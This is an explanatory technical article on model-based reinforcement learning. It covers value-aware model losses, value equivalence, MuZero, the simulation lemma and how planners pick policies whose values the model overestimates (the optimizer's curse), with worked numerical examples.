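# When planning breaks a decision-aware model: policy improvement, model exploitation and pessimism

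## Learned models, planning and decision-aware training

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards. The program, or agent, takes an action in an environment (a board game, a simulated robot, a warehouse), receives a numerical reward and observes what follows. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of the environment that predicts rewards and what follows an action. A planner is any procedure that uses the model to search for better behaviour. It can try out thousands of actions in the model without taking any of them in the environment.

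Learned models always contain errors, and some errors matter more than others. The traditional method trains the model to predict the agent's next observation as accurately as possible. Decision-aware methods train it so that the values computed with it are accurate, whether or not its predicted states are. However, these methods target accurate values only for the behaviour used in training, and a planner is meant to find different behaviour.

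### Basic definitions, with a robot and a gap

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P^*(s'|s,a)$ for the next state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A robot must fetch a parcel from the far side of a gap. It can take a bridge, which always works but carries a 2-point time penalty. It can also jump, which has no penalty but lands it on the far side with probability 0.7 and in a ditch with probability 0.3. The task ends when the robot picks up the parcel, which earns 10 points, or lands in the ditch, which earns nothing.

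A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state; "always take the bridge" is a policy. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the far side has value 10 and the ditch 0. At the start, the bridge policy has value $-2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$ and the jumping policy has value $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 10 = 6.3$, so switching from jumping to the bridge is a policy improvement.

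The Bellman operator turns this arithmetic into a general procedure. It takes any guess $v$ at the value function and returns a new guess that looks one step ahead:

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim P^*}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big].$$

Starting from a guess of zero everywhere, one application for the bridge policy gives $-2$ on the near side and 10 on the far side. A second gives 7 on the near side, and after that nothing changes. Repeated application converges to $V^\pi$ from any starting guess. A model-based agent runs the same calculation with learned probabilities $\hat P$ in place of $P^*$.

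Occupancy measures how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies sum to one. Under the bridge policy, the pair "near side, bridge" has occupancy 0.1 and "near side, jump" has occupancy zero. A log of bridge crossings therefore contains no data about jumping, however many crossings it records.

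### Planning with a model

Tree search builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. Each branch is an action, the model predicts the reward and the state that follow, and a value estimate approximates the total reward beyond the leaves. Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree through repeated simulations, most of which follow branches that have scored well so far.

A planner can also optimize a whole sequence of actions without a tree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how the control algorithm TD-MPC2 does this. The algorithm keeps a bell-shaped distribution over each of the next few actions and draws many candidate sequences. It scores each one by running it through the model and adding a value estimate at the end, then shifts the distributions towards the best-scoring candidates and repeats. The agent executes only the first action of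 the resulting sequence, then plans again.

The remaining approach uses the model to generate practice data for a policy. It descends from Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990), which follows each real step with value updates on transitions drawn from the model. In Sutton's maze experiment, as Rawat recounts it, an agent making fifty simulated updates per real step came close to the best route in about three episodes, compared with about twenty-five for an agent making none. Because errors accumulate as a simulation runs, modern versions simulate short trajectories that start from states the agent has actually visited. In one of these, MBPO, trajectories of five to fifteen steps usually worked best, and those longer than about twenty-five were too inaccurate to help.

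### Fresh interaction and fixed datasets

Most model-based agents repeat a loop in which they act, add the results to their data, refit the model and improve the policy. In *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out that every change of policy also changes the occupancy, so old data describe the new policy less well than the old one. Collecting new data with the new policy can remedy this. If a faulty model makes jumping look attractive, the robot jumps, lands in the ditch three times in ten, and then refits the model on data that include those landings.

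Offline reinforcement learning has no such remedy because the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Further interaction is ruled out, usually because trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. The behaviour policy is the policy (or mixture of policies) that collected the data, and coverage is the degree to which the data include the state-action pairs that some other policy would visit. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) note in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that offline methods typically freeze the model after initial training. These methods then need some other protection against the model's errors, such as pessimism, which judges each policy by a low estimate of its value.

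### Two ways to score a model

Maximum likelihood is the usual training method. It picks the model that gives the observed next states the highest probability:

$$\max_{\hat P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\big[\log \hat P(s'|s,a)\big],$$

where $D$ is the dataset. With a handful of states this comes down to counting: if 70 of 100 recorded jumps reached the far side, the model's probability is 0.7. With neural networks, gradient descent does the fitting. In the limit of plentiful data the method minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

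Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called this kind of loss "an overkill", since it ignores what the planner will do with the model. A planner that works with Bellman operators uses the transition probabilities only to average the value of the next state. So the one-step value-aware loss compares those averages and nothing else:

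$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\Big(\sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - \sum_{s'} P^*(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big)^2\Big].$$

The difference shows up if the robot can also see a screen that is lit at random half the time and does not affect the parcel. The camera records the screen wherever the robot lands, so the screen is part of the state. Suppose the model is so limited that training can reach only two candidates for the jump. Candidate A has the correct landing odds but gives the screen a 0.9 chance of being lit. Candidate B has the correct odds for the screen but gives the jump a 0.9 chance of success.

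| | KL divergence | Predicted next-state value (true: 7) | Squared value error | Planner's choice | True value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.51 | 7 | 0 | bridge | 7 |
| Candidate B | 0.15 | 9 | 4 | jump | 6.3 |

Maximum likelihood selects model B because it predicts the camera image better. With B, the planner estimates the jump's value at 8.1, chooses it over the bridge, and loses 0.7 points. The value-aware loss selects model A.

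The example depends on limited capacity, because a model that could represent both the screen and the landing odds would do well on both losses. But realistic environments always contain more detail than a model can represent. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand, 2021) gives the case of a self-driving car, which does not need to model the leaves moving on the trees to stop at a red light.

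Maximum likelihood training guarantees accurate values if it makes the KL divergence small enough. Farahmand (2018) explains in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* that the error in the expected next-state value is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the largest value. But this bound can be very loose. For candidate A, it allows an error of about 10, while the actual error is zero. A more principled defence of maximum likelihood is Bayesian. Wei and colleagues observe that learning from one-step transitions is optimal in theory if the agent plans with its full uncertainty about the model. But tracking that uncertainty is generally intractable.

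The value-aware loss also leaves open the choice of $V$ in the formula. This is the value target, the value function against which the loss measures the model's error, and nobody knows the right one in advance. The 2017 method guarded against the worst case over a class of value functions, which is a hard optimization problem. Farahmand's iterative version instead uses the planner's current estimate as the target. It fits the model to that estimate, uses the model to compute the next estimate, and then fits the model again. The choice of target matters because if $V$ is the same in every state, like the all-zero guess that started the Bellman calculation above, every model has zero loss, including candidate B.

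### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to maximize likelihood and then used to plan for maximum reward, so the method relies on higher likelihood leading to higher reward. To test this, they trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They scored each model by its likelihood on several datasets and by the reward that a planner earned with it. When the data came from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. When the data represented the full range of states and actions, there was no clear trend.

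They also deliberately built a bad model. Starting from a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, they adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training does not search for such models, so the result is little evidence of how often they arise. It does establish that likelihood cannot distinguish the good model from the bad one, and that a small change to the good model can produce the bad one.

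### MuZero and value equivalence

The best-known decision-aware model belongs to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched with the true rules of each game, which MuZero replaces with a learned model. An encoder turns the board position or recent screen images into a latent state, an internal array of numbers. Given a latent state and an action, a dynamics network predicts the reward and the next latent state. From any latent state, a value head estimates the future reward and a policy head gives a probability for each action. Monte Carlo tree search runs entirely on these latent states, favouring actions with high estimated value, high probability and few visits so far. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in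 Atari video games, the program picks its move according to how often the search visited each one.

In training, MuZero runs its dynamics network for five steps on the actions taken in recorded play. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the observed one and the predicted policy with the visit counts from the search. It compares the predicted value with the final result in board games, and in Atari with the next few rewards plus the search's value estimate after them. No term compares a latent state with the true state of the game. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set what was then a record across 57 Atari games.

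MuZero's loss was not derived from Farahmand's, but the two are closely related. *λ-models* (2023) treats them as members of one family that differ mainly in the value target, and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that both have faults when the model is random. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalizes their common idea by defining a model as value equivalent to the environment if the two agree on Bellman updates for a given set of policies and a given set of functions.

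Grimm and colleagues also tested the capacity argument. They restricted how complex a model could be, trained it either by maximum likelihood or for value equivalence, and ran the resulting policies in the real environment. On two small grid tasks, models trained for value equivalence produced better policies in every setting shown, and the gap was largest under the tightest restrictions. They mostly did better on cart-pole too. All the training data came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Because such a policy eventually tries every action, the experiments are good evidence about limited capacity but don't test the effect of missing data.

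### Fitted to one set of policies, used to find another

Missing data are the harder case. Suppose the robot's log contains only bridge crossings. Both losses average over the logged state-action pairs, so the jump contributes nothing to either, and candidates A and B score the same. The prediction for a jump then depends arbitrarily on the model's design. In the counting method, Luo and colleagues give an untried action an equal chance of leading to every state, as a placeholder. A neural network extrapolates from the logged crossings. If it happens to extrapolate to candidate B, the planner will send the robot over the edge, whichever loss was used to train the model.

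If the log does contain jumps, the data can rule out candidate B, but only if the loss uses a value target that separates the far side from the ditch. If the model was trained with the flat value target, refitting it with a better one would be enough to rule out B, without collecting any new jumps.

Real systems face both situations at once. MuZero learns from games played by its own earlier policies, so He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, expected its model to be unreliable for policies it had never executed. Wei and colleagues quote a theoretical bound that supports this expectation. The bound on the error in a policy's predicted value has one part that shrinks as the model improves on the behaviour policy's data, and a second that grows with the distance between the evaluated policy and the behaviour policy. Greater accuracy on the old data does not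 reduce this second part. A planner that improves on its starting policy has, by definition, moved away from it.

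## Why value equivalence holds only for a chosen set of policies

Value equivalence turns "accurate for the behaviour used in training" into an exact condition. For a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a number to each state, Grimm and colleagues require that

$$\hat T_\pi v = T_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V},$$

where $\hat T_\pi$ is the model's Bellman operator. The condition does not restrict what the model predicts for policies outside $\Pi$ or functions outside $\mathcal{V}$. Many different models can satisfy it, and a planner that stays inside the two sets gets the same results from all of them.

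### How the two sets narrow the choice of model

Each new policy or function adds equations, so the set of valid models can only shrink or stay the same. The true model satisfies every equation, so it belongs to every such set if the model class contains it. With all policies and all functions, no other model is left.

Some policies and functions can be added to the chosen sets without placing further constraints on the model. A Bellman update averages over actions, so a model that gives the right update for each action also gives the right update for any mixture of them. This is why Grimm and colleagues need only $|A|$ policies, one for each action, to cover all policies. Similarly, if the rewards are known, agreement on a few functions extends to every weighted sum of them. An agent whose value estimates are always weighted sums of ten fixed features therefore needs a model that is right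 only about those ten features.

They also work out how fast the set shrinks. With known rewards, a transition model has $(|S|-1)|S||A|$ free numbers, because the probabilities for each state-action pair must sum to one. Take $m$ policies that are linearly independent in every state, and $k$ linearly independent functions. The set of value-equivalent models then has dimension at most

$$|S|\,(|S||A| - mk).$$

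With four states and two actions, there are initially 24 free numbers. If $\Pi$ contains two policies, "always the first action" and "always the second", each independent function lowers the bound by 8, and four functions bring it to zero. With only one policy, each function lowers the bound by 4, and since four states allow only four independent functions, the bound never falls below 16.

The bound is loose because its proof doesn't use the rule that probabilities sum to one. With that rule included, a model that must match the environment on all functions for one policy still has 12 free numbers. If the policy is deterministic (it always takes the same action in a given state), these are the three free probabilities of the untaken action in each of the four states. A model can therefore match the environment on every function for one deterministic policy and still predict anything for the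 actions that policy never takes.

### An example with two equally valued states

An agent starts in state $s$, where action $a$ leads to state $x$ and action $b$ leads to state $y$. The agent then takes one more action, $c$ or $d$, and the task ends, so we can ignore discounting. In $x$, both actions give a reward of 1. In $y$, $c$ gives a reward of 1 and $d$ gives 10. The current policy chooses $c$ in $y$, so $x$ and $y$ both have value 1 under this policy.

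Suppose a model has the correct rewards but swaps the first two transitions, so that $a$ leads to $y$ and $b$ leads to $x$. The predicted and real next states both have value 1, so the one-step value-aware loss is zero, even if the log contains thousands of examples of every action in every state.

| Plan | Payoff in reality | Payoff in the swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $c$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$, then $c$ | 1 | 1 |
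| $a$, then $d$ | 1 | 10 |
| $b$, then $d$ | 10 | 1 |

The swapped model gives the right value for every policy that plays $c$ in $y$. A planner, however, searches for better policies, including ones that play $d$ in $y$. The model correctly gives $d$ a reward of 10 there, but it wrongly has $a$ leading to $y$. The planner therefore chooses $a$ then $d$, for which the model predicts 10, and gets 1. Choosing $b$ then $d$ would have given it 10.

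Maximum likelihood avoids this error on the same data. In the log, $a$ leads to $x$, and the swapped model gives that event probability zero, so any model that allows it scores better. The value-aware loss can also rule out the swapped model if the value target changes. Under a policy that plays $d$ in $y$, state $y$ is worth 10 and $x$ is worth 1, so the swapped model has a squared error of 81 on both $a$ and $b$. Refitting to this target corrects the model without new data.

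Actions missing from the log, such as the robot's jump, are a different problem. If the behaviour policy never took $b$ in $s$, neither maximum likelihood nor any value target can correct the model's prediction of where $b$ leads. The agent can learn this only by trying $b$ in $s$.

Some methods deliberately use ties like the one between $x$ and $y$. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals with a fixed dataset, treats two predicted states as interchangeable if its value function gives them the same score for the goal. This constrains the model less than matching the actual future states would. The method also keeps the improved policy close to the data, which limits how far the planner can move from the behaviour on which those scores are based.

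### Proper value equivalence

The definition leaves open which functions to put in $\mathcal{V}$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed that choice by repeating the Bellman update until every function converges to the policy's value function. The condition then becomes

$$\hat V^\pi = V^\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi,$$

where $\hat V^\pi$ is the value function of $\pi$ in the model. Only the set of policies remains to be chosen.

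A one-step loss can still enforce this condition by checking each policy only against its own true value function. If one update in the model leaves that function unchanged, so that $\hat T_\pi V^\pi = V^\pi$, then $V^\pi$ is a fixed point of the model's Bellman operator. The operator's only fixed point is the model's own value function, so the two value functions must be equal.

This is a much weaker requirement than agreement on all functions, and many models can meet it even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. A model of the robot and the gap could predict that the irrelevant screen is always lit and still meet it. Grimm and colleagues also inspected a model trained for proper value equivalence on Four Rooms, a grid of 104 cells in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The model's trajectories contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow, but these errors cancelled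 out in the values.

A model can be properly value equivalent for a single policy $\pi$ and still be useless for planning. In one such model, no action ever moves the agent, and every step in state $s$ gives a reward of $(1-\gamma)V^\pi(s)$. The discounted total from $s$ is exactly $V^\pi(s)$, but planning can't improve the policy because every action has the same result. The 2021 proofs use this construction for environments with one action, but it works for any single policy.

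The single-policy case matters because of MuZero. Grimm and colleagues show that minimizing a simplified version of MuZero's loss lowers an upper bound on the proper value equivalence error for the single policy that generated the data. The derivation replaces MuZero's actual loss with squared errors, treats the search's value estimates as equal to the network's, and assumes that value errors are smooth. It also averages over the recorded action sequences, whereas MuZero checks its predictions along each sequence, so the actual loss is somewhat stricter than the theorem suggests.

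They then added policies by storing the value functions of up to 128 earlier policies during training and requiring the model to predict those values too. On 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of play each, the median score rose, and a test across games gave $p = 0.044$. Results varied by game. The score rose from about 27,500 to 141,700 in Seaquest but fell from about 79,400 to 54,100 in Wizard of Wor. With three runs per game, this is modest evidence that a wider set of policies helps.

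### Why every deterministic policy counts

If a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, a planner can use it to find a policy that is optimal in the real environment. A finite Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy $\pi^*$. Let $\hat\pi$ be a deterministic policy that is optimal in the model. If $\hat\pi$ were not optimal in the real environment, $\pi^*$ would have a higher true value in some state. The model has the correct values for both policies, so $\pi^*$ would also have a higher value than $\hat\pi$ in that state of the model, which contradicts the optimality of $\hat\pi$ there.

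Removing one policy from the set can destroy this guarantee. If the missing policy is the only optimal one, the model can undervalue it, in which case the planner returns a worse one. In the example with $x$ and $y$, one wrong value is enough. Suppose that in the model both $a$ and $b$ lead to $x$. The model gives the right values for "$a$ then $c$", "$b$ then $c$" and "$a$ then $d$", and the right rewards for $c$ and $d$ in $y$. But it values "$b$ then $d$" at 1 when the true value is 10, so the planner has no reason to choose $b$.

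Grimm and colleagues conclude that, without further information about the environment, no smaller set of policies guarantees optimal planning. This is a worst-case argument, and planning with a model trained on fewer policies may still work well. But the guarantee cannot be achieved in practice, because even Four Rooms, with 104 cells and four actions, has $4^{104}$ deterministic policies, or about $4 \times 10^{62}$.

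### Matching deterministic policies does not cover stochastic ones

A stochastic policy chooses its action at random, with fixed probabilities in each state. A model can have the right values for all deterministic policies but the wrong values for some stochastic ones, as a small example shows.

The discount factor is 0.9. The environment has a starting state $s$, which gives no reward, and three absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. The absorbing states give rewards of 1, 1.1 and 0 per step, so their values are 10, 11 and 0. In the real environment, action $a$ leads from $s$ to the state with value 10. In the model, $a$ stays at $s$ with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to the state with value 11. Action $b$ leads from $s$ to the state with value 0 in both the environment and the model.

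The policy "always $a$" is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ in the environment. In the model, its value $V$ satisfies $V = 0.9\,(0.5V + 0.5 \times 11)$, which also gives 9. "Always $b$" is worth 0 in both. The model therefore gives every deterministic policy the same value as the environment does.

Now let the policy choose $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. In reality it is worth $0.5 \times 9 = 4.5$. In the model,

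$$V = 0.5 \times 0.9\,(0.5V + 5.5), \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{2.475}{0.775} \approx 3.19.$$

The values differ because the model can return the agent to $s$, where the policy draws an action again and may pick $b$. If the agent plays $a$ with probability $p$, the true value is $9p$, while the model's value is $4.95p/(1-0.45p)$. The two are equal only at $p=0$ and $p=1$.

This supports Proposition 5 of Grimm and colleagues, that a model can match an environment on all deterministic policies without matching it on all stochastic ones. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) claim the opposite in Proposition 2 of *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, but that proposition is false as stated. Their proof assumes that a policy's occupancy is linear in its action probabilities, which fails when the agent can return to a state. The proposition would be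 true of an agent that tossed a coin once, at the start, and then followed either "always $a$" or "always $b$". Such an agent earns 4.5 in both the model and the environment. The proposition also holds if no state can recur in either the environment or the model. It is part of a preliminary discussion of what a simulator should match. The paper's main subject is training a model against a policy chosen to expose the model's largest errors.

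The gap does not harm a planner that searches for an optimal policy, because a deterministic one always exists. It matters if the agent has to evaluate or use a stochastic policy. An agent using this model to choose between the even mixture and another option correctly valued at 4 would choose the wrong one.

Leaving out stochastic policies can even improve planning when a model has limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues trained limited-capacity models of Four Rooms, some on deterministic policies and others on stochastic ones. As they reduced the capacity, the models trained on deterministic policies produced better plans than those trained on stochastic ones. Requiring equivalence only for deterministic policies leaves more acceptable models, so a small network or matrix is more likely to be able to represent one of them.

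### Approximate value equivalence

Trained models rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) replaces each equality with a tolerance. If the model's value for every policy is within $\epsilon$ of the true value in every state, the planner's policy is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best policy. This is because the model can undervalue the best policy by up to $\epsilon$ and overvalue the planner's choice by up to $\epsilon$.

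This argument involves only two policies, the best one and the one the planner picks. Nobody knows either before planning, so the guarantee covers all policies. In the swapped model, the planner's choice is worth 9 less than predicted and the best policy is worth 9 more. The bound allows a loss of 18, and the actual loss is 9.

Training usually controls the error of one Bellman update, and these errors add up over time. Let $\epsilon$ now be the largest one-step error, and suppose that the value functions used as targets are themselves estimates, with errors of at most $\epsilon_V$. If both limits hold for all policies, the planning loss is at most

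$$\frac{2\,(\epsilon + 2\gamma\,\epsilon_V)}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both errors equal to 0.1, this comes to 5.6, which is a weak guarantee in an environment where the best policy is worth 10.

A model with limited capacity fits each function less accurately as the set of functions grows. Grimm and colleagues tested this on Four Rooms by capping the rank of the model's transition matrices and fitting the models to between 1 and 19 randomly generated functions. Among the models with the least capacity, some fitted to few functions planned better than those fitted to more. Adding policies or functions to the training loss may therefore make a small model worse for planning.

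### When values reveal the transitions

The opposite question is how much agreement on values it takes to leave only one possible model. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, answer it for Q-values. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. In their setting the reward depends on the state that the agent reaches, so

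$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,M(s'), \qquad M(s') = r(s') + \gamma V^\pi(s').$$

If the Q-values, the policy and the rewards are known, then $M$ is known too, and only the transition probabilities $P$ are missing.

In a deterministic environment, each action leads to a single state, and its Q-value equals $M$ at that state. If no two states share the same $M$, the Q-value identifies the next state. This fails in a maze that rewards only reaching the exit, because any two cells at the same distance from the exit have the same value. Letcher and colleagues prove that almost every reward function avoids such ties, so the Q-values of one policy identify a finite deterministic environment completely. Adding a little random noise to the rewards breaks the ties.

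But a broken tie gives little protection if the gap is small. Suppose state $x$ in the earlier example pays 1.1 instead of 1. The swapped model no longer has zero loss, but its squared error on $a$ and $b$ is only 0.01, so a small estimation error could hide the difference. Its prediction for "$a$ then $d$" is still too high by 8.9. Similarly, Letcher and colleagues prove that no method can be sure of recovering the transitions once the errors in the Q-values reach half the smallest gap between states.

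In a stochastic environment, the Q-values for one reward function are generally not enough to identify the model. For example, a certain move to a state with $M = 5$ has the same Q-value as an even chance of reaching a state with $M = 0$ or one with $M = 10$. Each reward function gives one equation per state-action pair, but each pair has $|S|$ unknown transition probabilities. With at least as many reward functions as states, the Q-values almost always identify the model. Fewer reward functions are enough if each action can lead to only a few states.

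Using more policies with the same reward function cannot replace those extra rewards. For any number of states greater than or equal to four, Letcher and colleagues construct environments that cannot be identified using any single reward function, even from the Q-values of all policies at all discount factors. This fits the earlier finding that many models can satisfy proper value equivalence for every policy. These models all support optimal planning for the training reward, but their different transitions can produce different plans if the reward changes.

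In experiments, Letcher and colleagues recovered accurate transition models from far fewer goals than the theory requires. They trained agents on several goals, each with its own reward function, and then searched for the transition model that best fitted the learned Q-values. On Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, they used four goals that concerned only the fingertip's position. The Q-values were poor, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal on three new goals, including one to reach a target velocity.

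*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related result without using Q-values. It proves that the policy of an agent that can pursue many different goals determines an approximate transition model. The approximation improves as the agent gets closer to optimal and as it manages longer sequences of goals. For single-step goals, the error bound is trivial.

Rich sets of goals can therefore rule out models like the swapped one when the data already contain the information needed to do so. They do not solve the problem of unlogged actions, because the Q-value of an action that nobody has tried is itself an extrapolation, and a transition model recovered from it depends on that extrapolation.

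## How optimizing against a model selects its errors

A planner ranks policies by their values in the model, so it matters how far each of those values lies from the true one. The simulation lemma gives this gap exactly. Let $J(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ from the start of the task in the environment, let $\hat J(\pi)$ be its value in the model, and suppose the model has the correct rewards. Then

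$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'|s,a)-P^*(s'|s,a)\big)\,\hat V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

where $d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy in the real environment and $\hat V^\pi$ is its value function in the model. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states the lemma for the size of the gap. The signed version also shows its direction, which is positive when the model overvalues the policy.

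### Two ways a new policy changes the error

The proof subtracts one Bellman equation from the other:

$$\hat V^\pi - V^\pi = \gamma\,(\hat P_\pi - P^*_\pi)\,\hat V^\pi + \gamma\, P^*_\pi\,(\hat V^\pi - V^\pi),$$

where $P_\pi$ averages the next state's value over the policy's actions. The first term is the error from one step. The second is the original difference again, one real step later and discounted once. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly leaves a discounted sum of one-step errors, taken at the states the agent really visits. Occupancy is the same kind of sum multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which is why the formula divides by $1-\gamma$.

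Changing the policy changes the occupancy, and therefore which model errors affect the predicted value. The model that gave the robot's jump a 0.9 chance of success instead of 0.7 overstates the expected value of the next state by 2. Under the jumping policy, the jump has occupancy 0.1, so the lemma gives an error of $9 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 1.8$, which is the difference between the predicted 8.1 and the true 6.3. Under the bridge policy, the jump has occupancy zero, so the same model error has no effect.

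Changing the policy also changes $\hat V^\pi$, and therefore how much each error affects the value estimate. In the swapped model, switching from "$a$ then $c$" to "$a$ then $d$" changes neither the first action nor its transition error. But the value of $y$ rises from 1 to 10, so the same error, which had no effect on the estimate before, now produces an overestimate of 9.

A decision-aware loss can be out of date in both its value function and its occupancy. Refitting to a new target updates the value function, but accounting for the change in occupancy requires data on the newly visited state-action pairs.

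### How the error grows with the horizon

Jiang also gives a looser bound that drops the value function:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\,\lVert \hat P(\cdot|s,a) - P^*(\cdot|s,a)\rVert_1\,\big].$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and the norm adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Half of that sum is the total-variation distance, the share of probability the model assigns to the wrong outcomes. The bound grows with every error in the probabilities, including errors about the robot's irrelevant screen.

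The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. With rewards between 0 and 1, $V_{\max}$ also equals the effective horizon, so for a fixed error per step, the bound grows with the square of the horizon.

That growth cannot continue forever, because no value error can exceed $V_{\max}$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They follow the overlap between the real and predicted state distributions instead. If the model misplaces at most a share $\delta$ per step, at least $(1-\delta)^t$ of the overlap remains after $t$ steps. With correct rewards, this gives

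$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the older bound is 99 out of a maximum of 100, so it is almost uninformative, while the new bound is 49.75. Lobel and Parr also construct an environment and a model that reach the new bound. In the environment, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, but in the model it has a 1% chance per step of falling into a state with no reward. A 1% error can therefore halve a policy's predicted value, although most 1% errors have a much smaller effect.

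### Distribution shift and selection

The lemma applies to one policy at a time, however that policy was chosen. If the new policy visits no state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the data do, its average transition error is at most $C$ times the average on the data. A large $C$ means that the data are a poor guide to the policy. This distribution shift would arise even if the new policy were picked at random, in which case the model might overvalue or undervalue it.

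A planner selects for model errors when it evaluates many policies and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. A prediction can be high because the policy is good or because the model overestimates it, so picking the highest favours overestimated policies as well as good ones. This happens even if the model is equally accurate for every policy and right on average.

Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose $N$ plans are each truly worth 0, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest prediction is then, on average, $\sigma m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral, which for the maximum is

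$$m_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx,$$

with $\phi$ the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The best-looking of 10 plans promises about $1.54\sigma$, the best of 100 about $2.51\sigma$, and the best of 1,000 about $3.24\sigma$. All of them deliver 0. The average error over all the plans is still zero, so a test that averages over plans would find nothing wrong with the model.

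Only these numbers depend on the normal distribution. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) notes that the bias follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several unbiased estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values.

### Disappointment and loss

In this example the chosen plan turns out worse than estimated, but the planner loses nothing by choosing it, since every other plan is also worth 0. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing treatments from randomized experiments, separates the gap between the chosen treatment's estimate and its true mean from regret, which is zero exactly when the chosen treatment is the best one.

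The expected disappointment and the chance of picking the best option both depend on how much the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) report figures for three options in a correction to their paper. When the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. Across the same three cases, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% to 98%.

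Planning can therefore work well with a noisy model. If the true values of 100 plans vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, as the errors do, the plan that looks best has an average predicted value of about $3.55\sigma$ and an average true value of half that, $1.77\sigma$. The plan that is actually best has an average true value of $2.51\sigma$, so the planner loses $0.74\sigma$ to the model's errors. It still does much better than by picking a plan at random, and searching more plans would improve its result further.

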